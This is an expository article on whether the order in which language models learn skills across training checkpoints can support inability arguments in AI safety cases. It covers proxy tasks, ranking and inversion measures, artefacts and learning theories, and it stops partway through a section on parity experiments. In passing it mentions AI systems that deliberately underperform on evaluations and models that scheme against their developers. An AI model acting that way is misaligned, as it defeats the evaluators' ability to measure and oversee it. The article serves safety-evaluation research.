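# Order of skill acquisition across training checkpoints as evidence for capability prerequisites

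## The inference from learning order to inability

A language model acquires its skills gradually during training. Because developers save copies of the model along the way, researchers can later find out when each skill appeared. The order in which a model first manages different tasks is its learning order. This order matters for safety because developers sometimes argue that an AI system cannot do a dangerous task if it fails an easier one that, they say, the dangerous task requires. A record showing that the easier skill always comes first would seem to support this argument, but how much support it gives depends on what the record can establish about the two skills.

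Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Skills such as forming plurals and doing arithmetic arise at this stage because they help with prediction, without anyone setting out to teach them. Developers often then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, which researchers can load and test like a finished model. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested roughly twenty checkpoints from each of several openly available models. They defined a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold.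 Copying a string of letters emerged early in these models, and multi-step arithmetic emerged late.

### Safety cases and proxy tasks

This safety argument is usually part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

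An inability argument is an argument that a system would be safe even without safeguards because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give the example of a diamond that is safe from a robber because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because he is an infant (inability). They say inability arguments can provide strong evidence, but expect them to stop working as systems improve, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. Systems have since moved closer to that limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes frontier models such as Claude Mythos as increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own, and describes current tests as insufficient to rule out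 a given harmful capability.

Testers cannot let a model try to build a biological weapon to see whether it succeeds. Instead they use a proxy task, which is a task they can test that stands in for the dangerous one. For a terrorist who asks a chatbot for weapon-making instructions, Clymer and colleagues suggest a set of questions on weapon development, with a pass mark of 50 per cent. For a system that supports itself by earning money on the internet, they suggest opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online market for piecework.

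Passing such a test shows that a model can do the task, so a pass sets a lower bound on capability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) puts it. But a fail sets an upper bound only if the tester adds a premise that connects the proxy to the danger.

### The cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows where that premise enters. It provides a template for arguing that a system lacks the capability to cause unacceptable cyber risk. The template breaks that general claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it.

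The first step leads from the general claim to a list of risk models. A risk model names a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In the worked example, the AI system raises a person with no technical expertise to the effectiveness of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. (For novel attacks, which nobody can list in advance, the template relies on monitoring after release.)

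Next the developer derives proxy tasks from each risk model. Here the tasks are two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. One suite tests the discovery of vulnerabilities, for instance by asking which file contains the flaw, and the other tests exploitation. To set a threshold for each suite, the evaluators should know how non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search to help them.

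The last step is the evaluation. The system may work alone, work with hints from an evaluator, or assist human participants. The developer must also show that the evaluators elicited the system's best possible performance through prompting, tools and further training. This elicitation can fail if the evaluators do too little or the system deliberately underperforms.

Inferring inability from a failed proxy task requires a premise that links the proxy to the risk model. Goemans and colleagues set a demanding condition for this link, counting proxies as adequate if the system's failure to score above the threshold implies that the risk model "is of no concern". But they also define proxy tasks more loosely, as tasks on which performance correlates with the high-level capability, and they accept proxies as adequate either because they resemble necessary steps of the attack or because they predict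 success well. If the proxies do resemble necessary steps, the implication follows. Good prediction alone allows exceptions, in which a system fails the proxies but can still carry out the attack. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers check how well proxies predict performance on other tasks, and gives an R² above 0.25 on held-out data as an example of a passing result. A proxy just above that threshold leaves nearly three quarters of the variation in the target task unexplained.

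The template makes a similar assumption about risk models. Developers need to test at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated capabilities, on the reasoning that a system incapable of these is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. This assumes that a system that cannot carry out simple attacks cannot carry out sophisticated ones either. The assumption is fairly natural for human attackers. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) see no clear way to justify such an assumption for AI systems acting on their own, because these systems may do harm in inhuman ways that require no competence at the proxy.

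### Capability graphs and the five subclaims

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) give the more general form of the procedure in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. Threat modelling yields a capability graph, whose nodes are capabilities and whose arrows link one capability to another without forming loops. Evaluators then choose tasks that measure the nodes, run them, turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task, and combine these into a probability that it has the capability of concern. They note that in practice evaluators seldom draw the graph or write down the probabilities.

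Their arrows stand for "dependencies or influences". If B depends on A, a model without A can't do B, but if A only helps with B, B might be harder for the model but still possible. The graph must also include every capability that could lead to harm, and the tests must cover every node. If a node has no test, the evaluators need confidence that poor results on the existing tests predict poor results on the missing one, which again relies on the premise about easier and harder tasks.

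Balesni and colleagues treat the ability to reason about scheming (the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend) as a prerequisite for all harmful behaviour from scheming models. Yet they grant that somebody could fine-tune a model to plant vulnerabilities in code even though the model could never have devised the plan. The ability is therefore necessary for one route to the harm, but not for every route. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the same objection to part of a safety case named RobotCorp, where the argument from inability to scheme lacked a proof that every path to harm needs stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). The full RobotCorp case fills this gap by examining each path separately and adding controls.

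Clymer and colleagues break the inability argument into five subclaims:

1. A system that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out the harmful strategies on the list.
2. The system cannot do the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at those tasks.
4. The system will stay incapable throughout its deployment, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
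5. The testers are good enough, compared with malicious users and with the system itself, at thinking of harmful strategies.

Learning order bears most directly on the subclaim that links the proxy to the strategy, and somewhat on what Clymer and colleagues call a margin of safety. To show that a system is far from a dangerous capability, a developer can test it on component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous task, and report how many of these it can do. The results are informative to the extent that systems learn these tasks in order, before the dangerous one.

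Barnett and Thiergart argue that failure at a proxy task shows inability at the dangerous task only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. The argument fails if a model can do the dangerous task in a way nobody foresaw. They apply the same test to forecasts about future models, in which developers watch for a precursor capability as a warning. For example, they expect a model to manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they hold that nobody can yet rigorously justify such an assumption, and that both capabilities might arise together from some third factor.

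### Three claims about two skills

Three different claims are easily confused here, and two tasks from Liu and colleagues' task set help distinguish them. In one, the model is given *child* and must output *children*. In the other, it is given *child* and must output *CHILDREN*. The second is a composite task, which the researchers built by chaining two simpler ones, forming the plural and capitalising it. They stress that the composite task's dependence on the simpler ones describes how the tasks were designed, not what happens inside a model.

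| Claim | For the plural pair | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Order claim: A came before B in this run | This model passed the threshold for *children* at an earlier checkpoint than for *CHILDREN* | Better measurement of the same run |
| Prerequisite claim: B cannot be had without A | No way of training a model gives it capitalised plurals without plurals | One model, however trained, that has B and lacks A |
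| Precursor claim: any model that fails A fails B | Every model that gets *children* wrong gets *CHILDREN* wrong | One model that fails the test of A and passes the test of B |

Suppose the plain plural emerges at the fifth checkpoint and the capitalised plural at the ninth. The order claim is then true, but the emergence times fit at least two explanations equally well. One is that the model forms the plural first and then capitalises it, so it could not do the composite task until it could form plurals. Another is that it learned capitalised plurals separately, as whole words, and learned them later because capitals are rarer in its training text. If the second explanation is right, training a model on text full of capitals might reverse the order.

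Suppose another model is fine-tuned on pairs such as *child* and *CHILDREN* until it answers everything in capitals. When asked for the ordinary plural, it writes *CHILDREN*, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. This model fails the plain task and passes the capitalised one, so the precursor claim is false, although the order claim about the earlier run is still true.

Whether the prerequisite claim holds depends on what counts as forming a plural. If it means writing *children* in small letters, this model has lost the skill and the claim is false. If it means having the plural available in some form, the model still has the skill, the test failed to detect it, and the claim is true almost by definition. Anyone can defend a supposed prerequisite in the same way, by describing the skill abstractly enough that it is hard to deny the harder task needs it. But an abstract description also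 makes it harder to say which test would show that a model lacks the skill.

A developer who sees a new model fail A may want to conclude that it cannot do B. The order claim doesn't support this conclusion, because it describes the history of one training run and the new model may have a different history. The prerequisite claim is more relevant, but it applies to models that *lack* A, and a model that *fails* A could have failed because of poor elicitation. The precursor claim applies directly to models that fail A, so the conclusion follows in one step. Even then, B needs a stricter standard of proof than A, because the model has to fail at B whatever an attacker might try, not just on a developer's test.

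A prerequisite claim, combined with good evidence of elicitation, can serve as a precursor claim. A precursor claim can also hold within a limited class of models without a prerequisite relationship. For example, perhaps every model pretrained on ordinary web text that can write *CHILDREN* can also write *children*, because lowercase letters are very common in such text. A safety case could use such a regularity, provided that the new model belongs to the class and remains in it after users fine-tune the model.

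Every checkpoint is itself a model, so if the precursor claim is true of all models, B can never emerge before A in any run scored with the same tests and thresholds. An inversion, in which the composite or harder task emerges first, is therefore evidence against the claim unless noise explains it, and one clear inversion can refute the claim. Liu and colleagues counted 22 inversions among 76 cases. A run in the expected order is consistent with the claim, and many such runs in varied models make it more credible without proving it.

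### Skill prerequisites and gated tasks

Dangerous tasks are often gated, meaning that one step is out of reach until somebody completes an earlier one. For example, an intruder who has to log in to a server before copying its files cannot attempt the copying until the login succeeds. A gate looks like a skill prerequisite, but it is a feature of the task and its surroundings, whereas a skill prerequisite concerns which skills a model can have without which others. The plural pair has no gate, since nothing stops a model from writing *CHILDREN* straight away.

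Confusing the two can mislead a tester badly. The chance of completing the intrusion is the chance of logging in multiplied by the chance of copying the files once logged in. If the model never logs in, the trials give no information about its ability to copy files, which may be excellent. The effect is worse across checkpoints, because a tester who scores only complete attempts will never see copying emerge before logging in, in any model. That order comes from the layout of the task.

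The remedy is to get the model past the blocking step, in this case by starting it already logged in. For tasks on which current models score zero, Balesni and colleagues mention the related technique of breaking the task into smaller steps and estimating the chance of success from those. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends milestones within long tasks, so that evaluators can see gradual improvement. Milestones show how far a model got, but the steps beyond the last one it reached remain untested unless the evaluator also lets it start from those steps.

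A gate can support an inability argument without any theory of learning. If every path to the files leads through the login, a system that cannot log in cannot copy the files. But the argument fails if there is another path, or if someone else opens the gate. In the risk model of Goemans and colleagues, a human attacker works alongside the system and may supply the missing step. A system that cannot discover a vulnerability might still exploit one that the attacker found in a public bulletin, so a low score on the discovery suite alone would be weak grounds for clearing it. A skill that the system truly lacks is harder to supply than a password, because the attacker would have to train the system rather than give it one line of text.

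## How learning order is measured from saved checkpoints

Researchers need a model's training checkpoints to measure its learning order, but most developers publish only the finished weights. In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) observed that developers were disclosing less and less about their newer and more capable models. Public research on learning order therefore relies on a few model families whose developers released the checkpoints, training data and code.

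### The open checkpoint suites

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built a suite of models for this kind of research. They trained models of eight sizes, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Each training step, meaning one update of the weights, used about 2.1 million tokens. They saved each model before training began, at steps that doubled from 1 to 512, and then at every 1,000th step.

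All the Pythia models in each set were trained on the same text in the same order, so a researcher can look up exactly what text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. But when two sizes of Pythia learn tasks in the same order, the shared sequence of text may be part of the reason.

The original suite also has only one run for each size and data set, so researchers can't tell from it whether a learning order would recur in a repeat run. They need runs with different random seeds, which determine the model's starting weights and how its training text is shuffled. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds at each of five sizes, producing about 7,000 new checkpoints. The largest of these models has only 410 million parameters (weights), and on the harder benchmarks every size did no better than chance. The PolyPythias models are therefore good for studying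 how early skills vary between runs, but of little use for studying harder skills. van der Wal and colleagues mention another group that trained ten models of 7 billion parameters from different seeds but did not publish the checkpoints.

Later suites have larger models and far more training text. Liu, Qiao and colleagues released Amber, trained mainly on English, and CrystalCoder, trained on English and code. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes "thousands of intermediate checkpoints" for the second generation. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released all the intermediate checkpoints of the third generation, and their paper, *Olmo 3*, lists Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as other fully open models.

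| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion (8 sizes) | 300 billion | 154 per model, mostly 2.1 billion tokens apart | None |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million (5 sizes) | 300 billion | 154 per run, spaced as in Pythia | 10 seeds per size |
| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360, about 3.5 billion tokens apart | None |
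| CrystalCoder | 6.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 143, about 10 billion tokens apart | None |
| OLMo 2 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | 3.9, 5 and 6.1 trillion | Thousands across the family | Mid-training only |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 5.9 and 5.5 trillion | All that Ai2 saved | Mid-training only, at 32 billion |

Checkpoints in the OLMo suites are unevenly spaced. Ai2 describes the OLMo 2 checkpoints as at most 1,000 steps apart, which would be 4.2 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.4 billion for the two larger ones. But *Stage clarifications*, a post by the Hugging Face user Neelectric, lists early checkpoints of the 7-billion model at steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900, 2,000 and 2,150. For the 1-billion model, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* contains a rerun of the first 37,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. The rerun and the official run share only the checkpoint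 steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, which are about 21 billion tokens apart. Both runs began from the same weights, but Ai2 warns that they are not identical because training on large clusters is not fully deterministic, so researchers shouldn't combine their checkpoints into one training history.

The OLMo models also went through mid-training, a shorter stage on selected text that follows the main pretraining. Walsh and colleagues used it partly to teach skills the models still lacked, such as mathematics, and created synthetic examples to do so. A skill that first appears during mid-training may be late only because the developers held back the relevant data until then. They also ran mid-training several times on differently ordered data and averaged the resulting weights, so the final model is not a checkpoint from any single run.

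### From scores to a ranking

The researcher first chooses which checkpoints to test, since testing all of them takes a lot of compute. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) covers 20 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints for most sizes and all 154 for the smallest. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) uses 18, half of them from the first 3,000 of 143,000 steps. Choosing more checkpoints near the start helps to separate skills that appear early but leaves wide gaps later. Liu and colleagues took about twenty checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens. They report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, though twenty checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

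The next step is to score every task at every chosen checkpoint. Liu and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt and scored the answers by exact match. The scores below are invented percentages for a model A with six checkpoints. The composite task is again the capitalised plural.

| Task | 10bn tokens | 20bn | 30bn | 40bn | 50bn | 60bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 85 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
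| Capitalising | 40 | 84 | 92 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| Plural | 15 | 55 | 83 | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| Capitalised plural | 2 | 20 | 58 | 78 | 88 | 92 |
| Two-step sums | 1 | 4 | 15 | 38 | 64 | 83 |

The researcher then needs a threshold. An absolute threshold, such as 80 per cent, is the same for every task and model. At 80 per cent, copying emerges in model A at 10 billion tokens, capitalising at 20, the plural at 30, the capitalised plural at 50 and two-step sums at 60.

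A relative threshold is a fraction of the best score the model reaches on a task. The capitalised plural has a best score of 92 per cent, so a threshold of 80 per cent of that score requires only 74 per cent, and the skill emerges at 40 billion tokens instead of 50 billion. The result also depends on when training stops. If model A had stopped at 50 billion tokens, its best score on two-step sums would be 64 per cent, and the task would count as having emerged there even though that score is below the absolute threshold. Liu and colleagues found that models agreed much more closely when absolute thresholds were used. They suggest that a weak model can pass a relative threshold early without being competent at the task.

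To compare two models, the researcher ranks the tasks by emergence time in each and computes Spearman's correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's two ranks. Suppose a model B learns the same five tasks as follows.

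| Task | Emergence in A | Emergence in B | Rank in A | Rank in B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 10bn | 10bn | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Capitalising | 20bn | 40bn | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Plural | 30bn | 20bn | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Capitalised plural | 50bn | 30bn | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Two-step sums | 60bn | 60bn | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. With only five tasks, this is weak evidence of a shared order, since two random orderings would agree at least this well about 12 per cent of the time.

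Inversions are counted separately because they concern particular pairs of tasks, not the whole ranking. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, each part should emerge no later than the composite. They call an inversion weak if the composite comes before one of its parts and strong if it comes before both. The capitalised plural follows both parts in model A, but in model B it comes after the plural and before capitalising, which is a weak inversion. One could report this as one inversion in four part-and-composite pairs or as one in two composites, so readers need the denominator to interpret a published rate.

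The correlation can also be high when a composite task is learned before one of its parts, as happens here. With ninety tasks in the ranking, this inversion could occur in every model and hardly change ρ. The correlation therefore measures how far models share an order, but provides very little evidence about whether any particular skill depends on another.

### Artefacts of spacing, thresholds and format

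Widely spaced checkpoints can hide inversions. Suppose the researcher had tested only at 20, 40 and 60 billion tokens, and that model B's scores stay above the threshold once they pass it. Capitalising and the capitalised plural would both emerge at 40 billion tokens in model B. Because the rule requires only that a part emerge no later than the composite, this tie would count as the expected order, and the inversion would not be recorded. The correlation would also fall, to 0.58, with tied tasks sharing the average of their ranks. A fairer report would count ties separately, as cases where the checkpoints were too far apart to show which skill emerged first.

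Tasks that a model never learns have no emergence time, so Liu and colleagues tie them for last place, which can raise the correlation between models. Suppose we add five tasks to the example that neither model learns. All five get the average rank of 8 in both models, and the correlation rises from 0.70 to 0.96, although the order of the original five tasks is unchanged in each model. The increase reflects the fact that both models fail to learn the same tasks, not greater similarity in the order in which they learn the others. It would be better to report the correlation with and without the unlearned tasks.

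Ranking composites last when the model never learned them also makes the inversion count look better. A composite in last place cannot come before any of its parts, so it always counts as following the expected order, even if the model never learned the parts either. In Liu and colleagues' suite, composites that involve spelling a word backwards usually scored zero throughout training. An inversion rate is more informative if it covers only composites that the model learned. The cut-off also matters. A skill learned after the first trillion tokens counts as never learned, but those tokens are only about 17 per cent of the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

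Scores also fluctuate by chance, and the emergence time depends on the first score above the threshold. Many of Liu and colleagues' tasks have between 5 and 20 test items. On a ten-item test, a model that would get 70 per cent of all possible questions right has a 15 per cent chance of getting at least nine right and so passing an 80 per cent threshold. If it stayed at that level for five checkpoints with independent errors, it would probably pass at one of them by luck. On a test of 165 items, the size of their plural task, the chance at each checkpoint is well under 1 per cent. Short tests therefore tend to give emergence times that are too early, which could make two skills appear to be learned one after the other when the model is learning them together.

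One remedy is to require a score above the threshold at several checkpoints in a row, and Liu and colleagues tried requiring three. This guards against lucky scores, but if the checkpoints are widely spaced, it can miss a skill that emerges near the end of the run. More test items also help. Ettinger and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared small models, many of which scored at chance or differed by less than the noise in the benchmark. They used more examples for noisy tasks, dropped some tasks, and averaged the scores of related ones. Averaging is less useful for studying learning order because it hides the order within each group.

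Some dips are real, however, and a model can lose a skill after the skill's emergence time. van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy fell between roughly steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all but their largest model size. When Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested all 360 Amber checkpoints on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the score dropped at first and then began to rise.

The score also depends on the answer format. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions gets about half of them right. On a test of twelve such questions, the length of some of Liu and colleagues' logic tests, it has a 39 per cent chance of exceeding a 50 per cent threshold and a 2 per cent chance of exceeding an 80 per cent threshold. In an exam with lettered options, a model may assign the highest probability to the text of the right answer before it has learned to reply with the right letter. Walsh and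 colleagues compared small models on MMLU with a completion format, which scores answers by the probability the model assigns to their text, because this is more informative for models of that size.

Because of differences in format, the test of a part may also not measure the skill that the composite needs. Liu and colleagues test capitalising on single letters (*b* to *B*), but the capitalised plural requires capitalising whole words. A model could do one without the other, so learning the capitalised plural first would not show that it can capitalise words without knowing how to capitalise.

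### Composites and the product of their parts

A composite skill may also emerge after its parts for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose the model produces a capitalised plural by forming the plural and then capitalising it, and that errors in the two steps are independent. Its accuracy on the composite is then the product of its accuracies on the parts, so 80 per cent on each part gives only 64 per cent on the composite. To reach 80 per cent on the composite, the model needs about 89 per cent on each of two equally accurate parts, or about 93 per cent on each of three.

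Both parts of a composite skill would pass the threshold before the composite even if the model could combine them perfectly from the beginning, so the gap in emergence times doesn't show that the model had to finish learning the parts before it could start on the composite. The gap shrinks if the errors on the two parts overlap. A model that fails both steps on the same rare words, and on no others, will be as accurate on the composite as on either part.

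The product of the component accuracies gives a benchmark for when a composite should emerge. In model A at 40 billion tokens, accuracy is 95 per cent on capitalising and 90 per cent on the plural, so the product is about 86 per cent and the composite should already have emerged. Its actual score is 78 per cent, and it emerges one checkpoint later. This extra delay might reflect a separate skill of combining the steps, although one checkpoint is weak evidence.

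Inversions are harder to explain this way. A product of two accuracies cannot exceed the smaller one, so a model that produces capitalised plurals by chaining the two tested steps cannot be more accurate on the composite than on either step. At 30 billion tokens, model B scores above 80 per cent on the composite but not on capitalising. If the tests are sound, model B is producing capitalised plurals by some other method.

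### The placebo check

Even without the product effect, models might learn composite tasks after their parts just because composite tasks are harder. Models learn copying before nearly everything else, for example, but that doesn't show that arithmetic builds on copying. A placebo check estimates how often the expected order would appear between tasks when neither builds on the other.

For each composite, the researcher replaces the true parts with the same number of random simple tasks and keeps all emergence times unchanged. She counts how often these false parts emerge no later than the composite, repeats the draw many times, and compares the results with the count for the true parts. In the small example, the true parts come first in three of four pairs. The tasks available as false parts are copying, which comes before the capitalised plural in both models, and two-step sums, which come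 after it in both, so the false parts come first in two of four pairs. If the false parts had come first as often as the true ones, the order would be no evidence that the composite depends on its parts. Liu and colleagues give no such baseline for their inversion count.

The choice of placebos can decide the outcome. Liu and colleagues' simple tasks include some hard ones, such as three-step arithmetic and vocabulary tests. If the random draw contains many of these, the true parts will beat the placebos merely because the true parts are easier. The placebos should therefore resemble the true parts in difficulty, answer format and number of test items. But the researcher must not match them by emergence time in the run she is testing. The check depends only on those times, so the matched placebos would behave like the true parts by construction. She can estimate difficulty from other models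 instead.

Training runs repeated with different seeds allow a more direct comparison. If the capitalised plural depends on the plural, runs that are slow to learn the plural should also be slow to learn the capitalised plural, and this correlation should be stronger than for a placebo task of similar difficulty. PolyPythias has ten runs per model size that could be used for this test, provided that models this small learn the capitalised plural at all.

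## Theories of why skills are learned in an order

A model may learn capitalised plurals after plain ones because they build on the plain form, because capitals are rarer in its training text, or because plain plurals are simpler for the network to represent. All three explanations are consistent with the same learning order in every repeated run, but they predict different results if researchers alter the training.

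### Frequency and the quanta model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge consists of discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or an algorithm, and the network either has it or doesn't. Some quanta reduce prediction error more than others, depending on how often they help with a prediction and how much they help, and a well-trained network should learn the most useful ones first. In the simplest version of the model, all quanta help by the same amount each time they apply, so frequency alone determines the order.

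Michaud and colleagues assume that the k-th most common quantum helps on a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), a power law with α greater than zero. If the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, quantum k takes k^(α+1) times as long as the most common one. With α = 0.4, the tenth quantum takes about 25 times as long as the first. No quantum depends on another in this calculation, so a fixed order arises without prerequisites.

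They tested the idea on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each input is a string of bits. One part of the string identifies the subtask, and the network must then decide whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even (their parity). The network's error on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks. With more training data or a larger network, it learned more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier when they varied network size, perhaps because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

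Michaud and colleagues found that the Pythia language models' predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute to each prediction. So even if a model learns its quanta strictly by frequency, it may show no clear order of learning on the tasks that researchers test.

Independent skills can also look as if one triggers the other. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one of which appeared a tenth as often as the other. The network started to make rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one. The rare task took about twice as long to learn as the common one, not ten times as long. Liu and colleagues call this sequence the Domino effect.

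One explanation is that tasks compete within the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent adds together the changes that reduce the error on each task, so two tasks that depend on separate directions in the weights do not interfere. SignGD, a special case of the widely used Adam optimiser, keeps only the sign of each change. While a common task still produces large errors, it determines the sign for almost every weight, and a rare task has little influence until those errors have nearly disappeared. A skill that takes off just as another is complete may therefore have been delayed by the optimiser rather than by a need for the other skill.

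### Simplicity and saddle points

Two tasks can be equally common and still differ in how quickly a network learns them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated learning times for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. They divided the relationship between inputs and outputs in the training data into independent components. Each component has a strength s, which measures how strongly a pattern in the inputs correlates with a pattern in the outputs. If u is the strength that the network has learned so far, then, starting from small weights,

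τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Growth is slow while u is near zero, then speeds up, then slows again as u approaches s. The network therefore seems to learn nothing for a while and then learns quickly. Moving from a tiny starting value ε to within ε of s takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). With ε = 0.001, a component of strength 3 takes 2.7τ and one of strength 1 takes 6.9τ. The network learns the stronger component first, although neither component plays any part in the other.

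A pattern that occurs in more training examples usually contributes a stronger correlation, so frequency and simplicity are partly the same thing in these networks.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a more general account. It defines a function's simplicity by the number of units a network needs to express it. A unit might be a neuron or an attention head, the part of a transformer that selects which other tokens to use. Early in training, a wide network can behave as if it had only one unit. Its error levels off near a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but better settings lie nearby. Eventually the network moves away, starts using another unit, and approaches the next saddle point.

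The stages are separate for different reasons in different architectures. In linear networks, they are separate because the components in the data differ in strength. When Zhang and colleagues made all the strengths equal, the network learned every component in a single jump. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention used in transformers, they are separate because the head with the largest random starting weights outgrows the others. Equal strengths therefore shortened the plateaus without removing them, and so did adding heads. Larger starting weights also shortened the plateaus.

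Their analysis of training covers only two-layer networks. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a similar sequence in an idealised model of standard attention, from the strongest direction in the data to the weakest. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the connection between this process and the specialisation of heads in realistic transformers is not yet fully established. Luck may also affect the order. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), transformers with more heads reached a lower error on two synthetic tasks, and the paper proposes that this is because each head searches for the right pattern independently. If this is correct, a skill could emerge early in one run and late in another with no change in the data.

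A different optimiser can reverse the order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4. In a two-layer linear network, simplified Muon makes all components grow at the same speed, so the network finishes learning the weakest first. A component of strength 4 takes about a quarter as long to learn as a component of strength 1 under gradient descent, but twice as long under simplified Muon. The order also depends on the threshold for counting a component as learned. Under simplified Muon, the two components would tie if the threshold were an absolute strength that both can reach, but the weaker one would come first if the threshold were relative to each component's final strength. No optimiser could reverse the order of a skill and its true prerequisite,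 so repeating a small training run with a second optimiser is a useful check.

### Dependence in staircase functions

*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) describes functions in which learning one part helps with learning the next. Each input is randomly +1 or −1. A staircase function is a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a new input.

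The short staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ shows how this helps. The table compares it with the product x₁x₂ on its own.

| x₁ | x₂ | Product alone: x₁x₂ | Staircase: x₁ + x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the target is only the product x₁x₂, its average is 0 whether x₁ is +1 or −1, and the same holds for x₂. Neither input is informative by itself, so a learner has to test pairs. The staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ averages 1 when x₁ is +1 and −1 when x₁ is −1, so a learner can discover x₁ first. It can then subtract x₁ from the target, which leaves x₁x₂, and multiply x₁ by each of the other inputs until x₂ gives an exact match.

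The saving is much larger for longer products. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten inputs from 30, but a learner that adds one input at a time has to test at most 255 candidates (30 at the first step, 29 at the second, and so on). Gradient descent does not test candidates one by one, but Abbe and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained a five-layer network with 30 inputs. The network learned the ten-term staircase almost perfectly, acquiring the terms in order of length, but made no progress when the ten-input product was its only target.

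Even so, the short terms help gradient descent find the right weights without being strict prerequisites, because a network with those weights could compute the long product without computing the short ones separately. Abbe and colleagues also note that networks specially built to imitate other algorithms can learn whatever those algorithms can learn efficiently from examples. The staircase therefore shows that one skill can depend on another under a particular training method, but not whether a different method could teach the first skill without the second.

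### Parity experiments and progressive distillation

Liu, Liu and colleagues tried to distinguish dependence from difficulty with three parity tasks that appeared equally often. One used bits 1 and 2, another used bits 3 and 4, and the composite used all four. A small network began to learn the composite just after it reached perfect accuracy on the two-bit tasks. This could mean that the network built on the two-bit tasks, or merely that a four-bit parity is harder and gives a weaker signal at the start.

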